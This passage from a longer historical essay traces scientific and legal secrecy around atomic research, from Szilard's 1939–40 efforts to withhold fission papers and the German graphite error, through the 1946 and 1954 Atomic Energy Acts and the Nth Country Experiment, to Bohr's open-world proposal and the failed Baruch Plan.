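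The same arithmetic may reassure those who, like Fermi, think secrecy is the mistake. If six laboratories are each 90 per cent likely to suppress a finding that should be published, there is still a 47 per cent chance that at least one will publish it. The calculation shows how hard secrecy is to maintain, but it does not settle whether secrecy is worthwhile.

### The second attempt

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to publish on it. Szilard himself benefited from a French paper printed in October 1939, which he received early in 1940. It described how nearly a mixture of uranium and water could sustain a chain reaction. From it he concluded that graphite, a form of carbon, would probably work in place of water as a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many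 of them.

Szilard wrote this up at length in February and sent it to the *Physical Review*, asking the journal not to print it yet. He did this partly to use the paper's danger to get attention for the research. The government had promised money for graphite the previous autumn but had otherwise gone silent, so Szilard told Albert Einstein that he would publish unless the government asked him not to and took some action. Einstein repeated the threat more politely in a letter that reached President Roosevelt. It seems to have worked, as officials called another meeting in April.

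Madeline Mitchell, the journal's publications manager, promised to keep the manuscript in the New York office until Szilard released it, and Tate, the editor, accepted it for publication but asked him to condense it (Tate and Mitchell 1940). On 23 May Szilard told Tate that Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the government's uranium committee, had asked for a further delay. Briggs had no legal power to enforce this request. Weart reports that an admiral at the April meeting had suggested the scientists censor themselves, and that the government would do nothing more.

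Szilard had also thought about how secrecy would harm physicists without a reputation, and he suggested to Briggs that young physicists who gave up publication should receive extra pay. Around this time he persuaded Herbert Anderson, Fermi's graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

The graphite plan depended on how many neutrons carbon absorbed. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that it absorbed very few, so a graphite reactor looked possible. Szilard recalled that Fermi "really lost his temper" when he suggested keeping the value secret. But Pegram, who had decided in favor of publication the year before, asked Fermi to withhold it, and Fermi did.

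In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard the manuscript of his paper for the *Physical Review*. In it, Turner predicted that common uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that could itself undergo fission. He did not see that this element, later named plutonium, could be used to make a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that an official effort was under way, though there was hardly one. Turner agreed to delay publication.

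This informal method protected only those results whose authors knew Szilard or recognised the danger. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, of Berkeley, who had produced the element that comes before plutonium in Turner's prediction. They had not connected their work with fission, so a pledge of restraint would not have stopped them. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the publication.

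Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, proposed a censorship committee within the National Research Council, a scientific body outside the government, and wrote to journal editors to ask for their help. Editors would send possibly sensitive papers to Breit, who would circulate them to his colleagues for an opinion. Authors would eventually get their papers printed with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. As German troops pursued the defeated French army, the physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

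Smyth and Weart disagree about when Breit acted. Smyth says that Breit made his proposal at a meeting in April 1940 and that the committee took shape a little later that spring. Weart says Breit spoke up around the beginning of June. Breit may have raised the idea at one meeting and pressed it at another, but neither Smyth nor Weart says so. Both have him starting before the Berkeley letter appeared, so the letter did not prompt his proposal, though it helped his case.

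Weart's further claim that physicists ran the system with no government participation is a little too strong, because Smyth lists Briggs, who directed the National Bureau of Standards, among the members of Breit's uranium subcommittee. The withholding was still voluntary, since nobody had to submit a paper and no law punished an editor who printed one.

Fear of Germany was surely the main reason the second attempt worked far better than the first, but the design was also better. In 1939 Szilard needed every laboratory to keep its promise, whereas Breit needed the cooperation of a few American journal editors, and nearly all the important physics papers in the country passed through Tate's office. Careless authors mattered less because someone else would read their papers with the danger in mind. Breit was also asking for less, since he did not need Joliot or any other foreign physicist to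 agree.

The editors mostly kept their side of the agreement. According to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), Tate prepared eighteen withheld papers and letters for printing in March 1946. Two of them reported the discovery of plutonium, for which Glenn Seaborg and McMillan later shared a Nobel Prize. Richard Tolman, who had led the wartime project's committee on declassification, advised Tate that such papers belonged to their authors and that asking permission was prudent but not legally required. That freedom ended a few months later, when Congress made atomic information secret by statute.

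Szilard, meanwhile, was trying to publish his own paper. He was sure it contained nothing secret, but he told Tate that an author should not have to decide this from the standpoint of national defence. In May 1946 he read the official guide to what could be released, itself secret, and said he was satisfied.

### The graphite result and the German reactor

Weart writes of the second attempt at secrecy that if Fermi had published his value for carbon's absorption of neutrons, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed". German physicists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. On Weart's account, Fermi's silence left this error uncorrected. The Germans turned instead to heavy water, a rare form of water that they never obtained in sufficient quantity.

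The German error about graphite was real. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) re-examined the German reports and translated many of them in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II*. Physicists express neutron absorption in millibarns, and a lower figure is better for a moderator. Karl-Heinz Höcker had calculated that a chain reaction in carbon would fail at 7.8 millibarns. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested industrial graphite and put carbon at 7.5, give or take 1. Bothe decided that graphite was unsuitable without enriched uranium. Anderson and Fermi's secret figure was 3.0.

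But the Germans learned more than Weart suggests. In March 1940 Joos warned the Army that boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons, was the most dangerous impurity in carbon. Bothe assumed that his graphite was free of boron, but Wilhelm Hanle disputed this in April 1941. In its February 1942 report on the uranium project, the Army acknowledged that Bothe's graphite had contained boron. It still rejected carbon because it considered a purer grade practically impossible to produce.

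The historian Mark Walker had already challenged the story of a single fatal measurement in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). In his account, Army scientists knew that impurities mattered and thought suitable graphite could be made, but judged the cost too high when occupied Norway could supply heavy water. Park and his co-authors go further, arguing that Germany lacked the high-quality coke needed to make such graphite and that its steel industry badly needed the coke it had.

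The claim about secrecy depends partly on whether pure graphite was merely expensive or beyond what German industry could make in wartime. The Army might have paid for expensive graphite after seeing an encouraging number from Fermi, but the number would have been of little use if industry could not make the material. The Army's own words in 1942 suggest that industry could not, although officials who no longer expect a project to affect the war may be quick to call its costs impossible.

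The American experience is better evidence, because the Americans knew from Fermi's measurement that carbon should work but still needed purer graphite. In February 1941, ten months after the measurement, Szilard wrote that beryllium and heavy water seemed more promising than graphite. One manufacturer told him that making graphite without boron would take more research than it wanted to do. In the winter of 1941–42, physicists learned of an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, and the government then gave graphite the highest priority in war production. Fermi's reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942.

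The secret number was not very accurate. Park, Herzele and Koeth attribute the error partly to a flaw in Fermi's method. A repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9, and the modern reference value is 3.8. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, had already assumed 3.0 in his first report in December 1939. Publication in the *Physical Review* would have confirmed one of the German physicists' own guesses.

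Publication might still have made a difference. Bothe was optimistic about carbon in June 1940, and a published American figure would have made him more suspicious of his own result the following January. He might then have looked harder for boron. But Hanle raised the problem of boron within three months of that result, and Germany still abandoned graphite. The secrecy may have prolonged German confusion by some months, but it is hard to find evidence that it prevented Germany from building a reactor.

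Withholding Fermi's paper may have misled allies as well. Joliot's collaborators escaped to England in 1940, committed to heavy water, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart counts them among the groups that Fermi's paper could have redirected. Stopping publication alone kept the paper from allies too, whereas the plan of 1939 would have sent such results privately to cooperating laboratories in England.

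### Flerov and the missing papers

The absence of fission papers from American journals also revealed information. In 1940 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. According to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Flerov, by then serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh early in 1942 to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and he saw that fission papers had disappeared from the American journals and that the best-known people in the field were publishing nothing. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort.

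Flerov's inference was sound because he knew that American physicists had published freely on fission until the middle of 1940, and they were unlikely to have all lost interest in the most exciting subject in their field. In Bostrom's terms, Breit's committee had protected the data but created an attention hazard, because Flerov could infer from the absence of papers that other people thought the subject worth hiding.

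It is harder to say how much this mattered. Soviet spies had obtained British assessments of an atomic bomb by the autumn of 1941, so Stalin's government did not depend on Lieutenant Flerov's reading of the journals. It restarted uranium research in September 1942, when it had both his warning and the intelligence reports.

It is also unclear whether Breit could have avoided the signal. He could have let through more of the harmless papers as cover, and his committee did pass some. But Smyth notes that war work soon absorbed most American physicists and that the flow of papers to the committee shrank almost to nothing. Flerov would therefore have found very little to read even without a censor.

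## Atomic information secret from birth under the Acts of 1946 and 1954

Gregory Breit's committee of 1940 could only ask physicists to hold back their papers. In 1946 Congress put nearly all information about atomic energy under legal control, whether or not an official had reviewed it. The habits of secrecy behind that law began during the war, partly among scientists.

In June 1940 President Roosevelt approved the National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body under the engineer Vannevar Bush that applied science to weapons. Its leaders knew that many officers doubted whether professors could keep secrets, so they took an oath of allegiance, made their chief investigators sign secrecy pledges, and adopted *compartmentalization*, the rule that nobody learns more secret information than a particular task requires. The classification specialist Arvin Quist points out in *Classification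 Under the Atomic Energy Act* that these civilian administrators imposed the rule before the Army, which is often assumed to have invented it. The committee's secretary came to think that the work had not needed such a rigid rule, but that it had probably made the armed services more willing to share their secrets.

The Army took charge of the bomb project in June 1942, and its director, General Leslie Groves, enforced the rule strictly. In *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, the historian Alex Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1 per cent of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of the book, adds that Robert Oppenheimer won an exception for the leading scientists at Los Alamos. He told Groves that they could make progress only if they discussed each other's problems.

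The explosion over Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb would work, which had been the biggest secret. Within a week, the government also released the Smyth Report. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, dates the release to 12 August 1945 and describes the delicate balance between openness and secrecy visible from the Smyth Report's first pages.

Henry Smyth and Richard Tolman, one of Groves's scientific advisers, wrote the rules for what the report could include. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* reproduces them. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists. It also had to be something that competent scientists already knew or could work out, have no real bearing on making bombs, or be something that a team of fifteen could discover in a good college laboratory within a year. (Quist treats these as three tests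 that every fact had to pass, but the wording he quotes joins the last two with "or".) The fifteen-person rule was in effect an estimate of how easily others could rediscover a fact, since Smyth and Tolman saw little point in keeping a secret that a small team could find out in a year.

The report sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, and Soviet scientists read it in translation. It also set an official limit on disclosure, so scientists who had worked on the bomb knew what they could safely discuss. A review by the Federation of American Scientists quotes Wellerstein's observation that officials can release some information to uphold the importance of withholding the rest.

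Scientists inside the project doubted that the information could be kept secret for long. In November 1945 a seven-member committee under Tolman, which included Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, advised Groves on what to declassify. The committee thought there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but it expected such control to weaken the United States "disastrously" in perhaps twenty years.

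### How Congress dropped the line between science and technique

Senator Brien McMahon's bill of 20 December 1945 largely followed the scientists' wishes. Richard Hewlett, then chief historian of the Department of Energy, traced its history in a study for Congress, printed in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" left basic science free, including theoretical knowledge and "all results capable of accomplishment". The techniques for accomplishing those results counted as technical information, which a new Atomic Energy Commission could restrict. In Bostrom's terms, the bill would have let the Commission restrict data but not ideas.

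McMahon's own committee abandoned this distinction in April 1946, partly because its members could not find a workable boundary. A measured property of plutonium, for example, is both a fact about nature and a number that a bomb designer needs. The senators were also unhappy with the Espionage Act, on which the bill relied. Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, told them that the act did not clearly stop a former employee from describing secrets aloud unless prosecutors could prove subversive intent, and that it did not cover military information that private persons had developed.

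News of Soviet spying in Canada and the United States broke during the hearings. Groves had leaked the Canadian story himself, and the historian Benjamin Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, thinks the law might have had no category of Restricted Data without the leak. That may give Groves too much credit, because according to Hewlett the senators already cared more about protecting "the secret" than about scientific freedom, and the spy stories reinforced that preference.

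The committee renamed the section "Control of Information" and replaced the two kinds of information with one, *Restricted Data*, which covered "all data concerning" the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that fuels them), or the use of that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the Commission decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

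The same senators admitted in their report that these were largely "secrets of nature", which other nations could and would discover, and that the protection grew weaker by the day. According to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a timeline on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, the House required the FBI to investigate every employee with access to the data and raised the maximum penalty for misuse or espionage to death or life imprisonment. Some members wanted to return the whole project to the Army, and the bill survived one crucial motion by nine votes. President Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

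### Secret without anyone's decision

Under the Act, information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, without any official deciding to classify it. Presidents regulate most other official secrets by executive order, and under those orders information is unclassified until an authorised official decides that it meets the criteria. Officials can release Restricted Data or, since 1954, move it to another category, but they have no other power over its status. Unlike ordinary classified information, it need not come from the government or belong to it.

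Suppose two engineers with no government connections work at home, one on a better radar and the other on a better atomic bomb. Under President Carter's order of 1978, no official could classify the radar unless the government acquired an interest in it, although the Patent Office could still impose a secrecy order if its inventor applied for a patent. The bomb design would be Restricted Data as soon as it existed, even as an unfinished sketch. Quist notes that inventors might not be allowed to possess their own work if they lacked a security clearance. The Act forbids communicating the idea to people without authorisation, but it does not forbid having the idea.

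Hewlett found that the Commission assumed from the beginning that atomic information was secret from birth, but its staff almost never used the words "born classified". In July 1947 Tom Clark, the attorney general, advised the Commission that Congress had apparently meant the Act to cover private work. He admitted that the Act would be clearer if Congress added a phrase such as "whatever the source or origin". The Commission sent his letter to its oversight committee in Congress, which took no action.

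The phrase came up publicly in 1953, when companies that wanted to build nuclear power stations were pressing for access to the technology. J. G. Beckerley, the Commission's director of classification, told Congress that information on power reactors was "'born' classified". Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a committee of New York lawyers, called atomic data "born secret" and proposed that most of it should be "born free". Under his proposal, Congress would list exceptions, such as weapons, and the Commission would have to give a positive reason for keeping anything else secret.

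### The 1954 Act and private researchers

Congress did not adopt Ruebhausen's proposal. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the definition of Restricted Data almost unchanged, though it added the "design" of weapons to their manufacture and use. The Act did, however, make information easier to release. The Commission could now declassify anything it could publish without "undue risk". The old test had been whether publication would have an adverse effect, and almost any useful fact might have one. The Commission also had to review its secrets continuously, and from 1955 companies could get permits to see Restricted Data with civilian uses.

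The Act also created a category that officials later named Formerly Restricted Data, which mostly concerns the military use of weapons. Despite its name, this information is still secret, but soldiers can see it with ordinary military clearances.

Congress left out another possible safeguard. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told a hearing in 1957 that a clause in the House bill would have ended the secrecy of any Restricted Data after three years unless officials specifically found that it should continue. Without that clause, a fact that nobody reviewed stayed secret indefinitely.

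The Commission still avoided saying outright that it controlled private research. Most companies wanted its data, so it could write secrecy rules into their contracts and permits. In other cases it relied on requests. In March 1950, for example, it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

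Gas centrifuges, machines that can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, made this approach harder to sustain. Several American companies wanted to develop them in 1960. The Commission feared that centrifuge plants would be cheap and easy to hide, but it also did not want American firms to fall behind the European firms that were already doing much of the research. In 1961 it extended its permit rules to centrifuge companies that did not want to see government data.

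In 1964 the Commission's staff drafted a regulation, Part 26, which stated openly that Restricted Data included information produced by any person, even one who had never taken part in government atomic work. Wayne Barrett of the Justice Department thought that Congress would have mentioned such a drastic power if it had meant to grant it, and he read several of the Act's secrecy provisions as applying only to people with a government contract or licence. Franklin Parks, a lawyer at the Commission, conceded that Barrett's arguments had "substantial merit", but argued from history that a Congress so anxious to protect the secret of the bomb could not have meant to leave private work uncontrolled.

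When the Commission published the draft in 1967, the New York City Bar Association replied that nobody had clearly put the question of private data to Congress in 1946 or 1954. The association was not quite right, because Patterson had complained about the gap in the Espionage Act, but one witness's complaint is weak support for so large a power.

Critics had called the regulation too vague, so the staff tried to define the secret subjects more precisely. Their colleagues objected that precise definitions would leave loopholes. The commissioners were still unpersuaded in January 1969 and never issued Part 26.

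The doctrine that atomic information was secret from birth persisted. In the 1960s, according to Quist, the Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies to stop their centrifuge research, and all four did. Late in 1969 KMS Industries, a Michigan firm, consulted the Commission about using lasers to produce fusion, which might also have helped weapon designers. The Commission went back to negotiating secrecy contracts that involved no money, a method its general counsel had dismissed two years earlier as "an inappropriate method of governing".

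### Two attempts to work out the secret

Secrecy from birth is most useful when outsiders cannot easily work out the secret. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) reconstructs how nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to show in the autumn of 1945 that outsiders could. William Stephens, an assistant professor of physics, led the group of five teachers and four graduate students. They had worked on radar during the war, had no connection with the bomb project and were not experts in the subjects they took on. They gave a series of seminars on atomic energy, drawing on the Smyth Report and published research, much of it from before the war, and turned their notes into a book.

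The publisher's advisers thought that parts of the manuscript were probably secret. Stephens and his colleagues first denounced censorship at a press conference, then agreed to send the book to the War Department. One section, on bomb design, alarmed the reviewers because it described an idea that was still classified. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, saw that he could ask the authors to leave out the whole subject, but could not be more specific without telling them which of their guesses were right. He recommended that the War Department say only that the book did not come from the project.

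Groves insisted that the section be cut. An officer accused the physicists of having seen secret reports, and Stephens answered that a suspicious figure had come from the *New York Times* and a suspicious word from the dictionary. The physicists agreed to the cut in July 1946, a few days before the new Act became law. The Commission, which took over in 1947, worried about the 30 or 40 copies of the original text in circulation. An FBI agent suggested that Stephens list from memory who had them, but Stephens first wanted to know what would happen to the people he named. The book appeared late in 1948 without the section, and apparently nobody reviewed it.

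The physicists had evidently guessed correctly, since Groves would hardly have fought over a wrong guess. They may not have relied on open sources alone, however. William Parsons, a naval officer who had worked on the bomb, suspected that they had tested their guesses in conversation with physicists back from Los Alamos, though Wellerstein reports no proof of this. They also had only a general idea, far from a design that anyone could build.

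Livermore, a government weapons laboratory in California, ran a more careful test in the 1960s called the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might be next to acquire the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) published the surviving documents, with many deletions. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two recent physics PhDs, to design a credible nuclear weapon from open literature. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could ask for unclassified computing and technical help. Dobson and Selden finished in the spring of 1967, after about three person-years.

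The organisers had the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no committee member's facial expression could reveal that they were on the right track. The physicists also needed security clearances, although they used no secret information, because anything they designed would be Restricted Data as soon as they thought of it.

The laboratory judged that the design would have worked. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer there, said it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", and Dobson recalled that the explosion would have been of the same order as that of the Hiroshima bomb. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, the State Department official Robert Fulton (1967) told colleagues that the result had fairly serious implications for arms control.

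This judgement concerned only the design, since nobody built the weapon. Frank thought that not just any three physicists could have done the same, because these men ranked in the top quarter of new American doctorates. They could also have Livermore run calculations for them on computers that a poor country could not have matched in 1964. The experiment is weak evidence of how well secrecy worked in 1946, because the three had two decades of later publications to draw on and knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

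For the hypothetical country in the experiment, designing the weapon was a small part of the problem. A colleague at Livermore estimated that the facilities to produce plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff. Frank also thought that stolen blueprints would reveal much less than people imagined, because weapon designers rely on practical skills that are hard to write down.

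The government disclosed little about the experiment beyond its use of open sources and its success. Government reviewers still withhold the bibliography, even though the physicists found every item in unclassified literature. This decision resembles the compilation argument, the claim that public facts can become a secret when someone puts them together. There is some reason for it, since a list of the useful sources would save the next designer much searching.

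### Whether the doctrine was worth having

Defenders of the doctrine worry that a private researcher might find a much easier route to a bomb and publish it before officials had decided to classify it. Quist describes this possibility as the assumption behind automatic secrecy. The government can't take back a publication, whereas it can later release information that didn't need to be secret. In June 1980 the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's powers over information, told Congress that the threat of terrorism and of more countries acquiring the bomb made the doctrine as vital as it had been after the war.

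This is a good argument for a temporary hold, but the Act imposed an indefinite one, and Congress had declined to set a time limit in 1954. Automatic secrecy also protects very little if the discoverer does not know about it or does not care. The Pennsylvania physicists lost their section because they asked the government for its opinion. A less cooperative group could have published first.

The charge of vagueness is strong, because people outside the system could not find out exactly what was forbidden. Harris (2021) observes in *How nuclear information has been hidden* that knowledge of what was useful for weapons was itself restricted. Kenyon complained in 1957 that nobody outside the declassification division knew for certain what it had released, so that outsiders dared publish only what they knew to be stale.

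The harm to research is harder to measure, since nobody can count the ideas that people did not have. The rules certainly excluded many potential researchers. Even after the Commission freed much basic science from secrecy in August 1948, scientists could not do unclassified work on uranium, plutonium or reactors. Lawrence Parsegian, a professor of nuclear engineering, told Congress in 1957 that classified reactor research had produced few patentable ideas, and he partly blamed secrecy. In 1956 the Commission had said that its rules did not interfere with peaceful development, but it was defending its own powers.

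Harris reports that the Commission also covertly extended the "Restricted" label to information that might damage its own position. It used the label to hide experiments of the 1940s in which researchers injected patients with plutonium without their consent. Hazel O'Leary, who became secretary of energy in 1993, released information about these experiments. Under her, the department declassified more than it and its predecessors ever had before, though Wilson writes that later officials quickly reversed this openness.

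The constitutional objection is that the Act restricts speech whether or not a particular disclosure would do serious harm. The law professor Mary Cheh, in a 1980 article that the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted, argued that the Act's definition covers harmless and even helpful information as well as dangerous information. She thought the Act would almost certainly violate the First Amendment if it applied to private work. She also argued that courts should not assume Congress had granted such a doubtful power unless it had said so plainly. Harold Green, a former Commission lawyer, accepted that Congress had granted the power but questioned whether it was constitutional.

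No court has finally settled the matter, because the only lawsuit against a private publisher unwilling to comply, over a 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb, ended before an appeals court ruled. Some officials nevertheless took the Act as a model for controlling research on codes.

The Energy Department has since partly addressed the objection. Under a 1998 regulation, only the secretary of energy or the deputy secretary can determine that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. Requiring a decision is hard to reconcile with the Act, under which the information was already secret without one. The secretary first used the rule in June 2001, for private work on a laser method of separating isotopes.

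Wellerstein doubts that the system has made the world much safer. Shapin quotes him as calling it "at best a form of 'security theatre'" and as saying that the world would not become measurably more dangerous if all the secrecy ended tomorrow. The Soviet Union and China could have built their bombs without American secrets, though spies may have helped. The Nth Country Experiment also supports his view that a basic design is not the main obstacle. His verdict is less convincing for centrifuges and lasers, because the secret there is how to make the scarce material itself. A government that relies on controlling that material has some reason to protect this knowledge as well.

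## Bohr's open world and the case that openness is safer

When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, most of its members assumed that Americans would be safer if other countries did not know what American scientists knew. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had reluctantly agreed to the 1939 pact on fission, had been arguing nearly the opposite since 1944. He thought that secrecy would give the United States and Britain a few years' lead but start an arms race, and that nations could control the new weapon only if they were open with each other.

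Bohr put this case to President Roosevelt in a memorandum dated 3 July 1944. He made it public six years later in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), which also quotes memoranda of March 1945 and May 1948. His prose is courteous and rather foggy. Robert Oppenheimer, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1964, said it was easy even for wise men not to know what Bohr was talking about. Put baldly, the argument is this:

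1. Any nation with enough industry will soon be able to make atomic bombs, because the physics is widely known and production will get easier.
2. Secrecy therefore gives the leading country only a temporary advantage.
3. A lead held in secret makes other countries suspicious, and they will build bombs in secret too.
4. Nations can prevent such a race only if they can check on each other, which requires openness about science, industry and military preparations.
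5. No nation will open itself up that far without some trust, and an early, friendly approach by the leading country could begin to create it.
6. The leading country should therefore approach the others while it is still ahead, and all of them should work towards an "open world".

Bohr's plan depended on an early approach. In March 1945 he warned that if the Allies waited until preparations for an arms race were well advanced, their approach would look like coercion, which no great nation would accept. He also wanted to disclose very little at first. Governments could ask one another what they would do if the known prospects of atomic physics came true, then share detailed information later as part of a system of control.

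By 1948, after two years of failed talks at the United Nations, Bohr had come to think that agreement on control of atomic energy would not come without openness first. He told George Marshall, the secretary of state, that America should therefore offer mutual openness before such an agreement. He now wanted openness to cover social conditions too, so that people in each country could judge how the others lived.

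### Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, learned in London about the bomb project, and went on to Los Alamos. Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr's first serious question there was whether the bomb was really big enough. In Washington, Bohr explained his ideas to Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, who passed them on to Roosevelt. Afterward, Frankfurter believed that the president wanted to discuss them with Churchill.

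*Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006) describes Bohr's meeting with Churchill on 16 May 1944 as a disaster. Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, had feared that the prime minister would not understand Bohr's "inarticulate whisper". Churchill, who was preparing for the invasion of France, spent much of the meeting bickering with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, while Bohr hardly spoke.

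Roosevelt was much warmer when he met Bohr on 26 August, and he promised to take the matter up with Churchill. But Roosevelt seldom explained his thinking, and visitors could easily mistake his charm for agreement. On 19 September he and Churchill initialled a short aide-mémoire at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code words for the project, rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" and insisted on the utmost secrecy. It also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill wrote to Cherwell that Bohr ought to be locked up, or at any rate made to see that he was close to committing "mortal crimes".

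Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone with Roosevelt's authority, to speak privately to Stalin, not to inform the world. Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, had an even more garbled account of the proposal. In *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), written three days after the Hyde Park agreement, he recorded his belief that Bohr favoured immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace kept by Britain and America alone.

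Bohr came under suspicion partly because the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza had invited him to Moscow by letter that spring. Bohr had worked with the British secret service on a polite refusal. He had also talked about the bomb with Frankfurter, who had no clearance. Bohr had told Roosevelt that friendships between scientists might help governments make a first, non-committal contact, but those friendships made him look like a security risk. But Bush wrote in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and General Groves both saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret matters.

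Secrecy also kept people who partly agreed with Bohr from helping him. Bush feared that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia, but he could not tell Roosevelt so on 22 September because Cherwell was in the room. Bohr wanted to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, but never did. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of his agreement with Churchill, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

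At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon, and Stalin wished him luck with it. Oppenheimer, who had recommended a serious talk with the allies before any firm decision to use the bomb, thought this was "carrying casualness rather far". Bohr's plan had depended on a frank conversation before the bomb was used, and no time was left for one.

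### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The American government came closest to Bohr's scheme in early 1946. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, headed a committee that asked five consultants to work out how nations could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was its only physicist. Their findings, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, appeared in March (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, 1946).

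The consultants unanimously rejected the first idea they considered, a treaty banning atomic weapons with an inspectorate to enforce it, because they concluded it would not work. The same plants can produce material for power stations and for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge a nation's intentions. A single plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Few able scientists would want to spend their lives looking for evidence of bad faith.

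The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Since nobody else could legally mine uranium, any unauthorised mine would be a warning sign, whatever its owner claimed to be doing. The Authority would carry out its own research, which would attract good scientists and keep them as well informed as anyone trying to cheat. It would also spread its plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would be alarmed but would still have the ones on theirs.

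This plan required the United States to give up its secrets in stages. UN delegates would first receive enough theory to understand the proposals. The Authority would get most of the remaining science once it was established, the industrial methods when it was ready to run plants, and the details of bomb construction last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped nation up to a year in a five-year effort to build a bomb. These disclosures would sacrifice little, since Richard Tolman's declassification committee had already recommended releasing all of these facts eventually, in America's own interest.

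Barnard and colleagues admitted that a nation might join in bad faith, but argued that if the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still have plants and bombs, and that its safety would depend less and less on keeping other people ignorant. Once the plan was complete, there would be no secrets about atomic energy. Bohr was still dissatisfied because he wanted the abolition of secrets to be the centre of the proposal.

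### The Baruch Plan

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority but added swift punishment for violators, which none of the five great powers could veto. The United States would stop making bombs only when the control system was working, and would disclose little more information until the treaty was ratified.

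Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones, but did not say how compliance would be checked. Neither government would accept being exposed first. The Americans wanted the Soviet Union to open itself to foreigners while they kept their bombs, and Gromyko wanted them to give up the bombs before anyone could verify that his own country was not making any.

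The Soviet position later shifted slightly. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, cabled Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviets for ignoring inspection, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November Stalin agreed to propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where his government had a veto. In late December the UN commission adopted the American plan 10–0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and it was a dead letter by early 1947, according to OSTI's *International Control*.

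Baruch's attack on the veto gave the Soviet government an easy reason to object, but a more tactful plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not either.

American policy was also contradictory. Oppenheimer wrote in *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1948) that Americans longed for a world that would gladly let them alone have the bomb, and that this was in "bleak contradiction" with their own proposals. Baruch offered the delegates a booklet of essential information on atomic energy that related to Senator McMahon's bill. Seven weeks later, that bill became the Act that made nearly all such information secret.

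The failure is therefore poor evidence against Bohr, who had wanted a private approach before the weapon was used. It also gives his supporters little evidence. Oppenheimer thought events gave little support to the view that earlier and more generous action would have succeeded.

### How well the premises hold up

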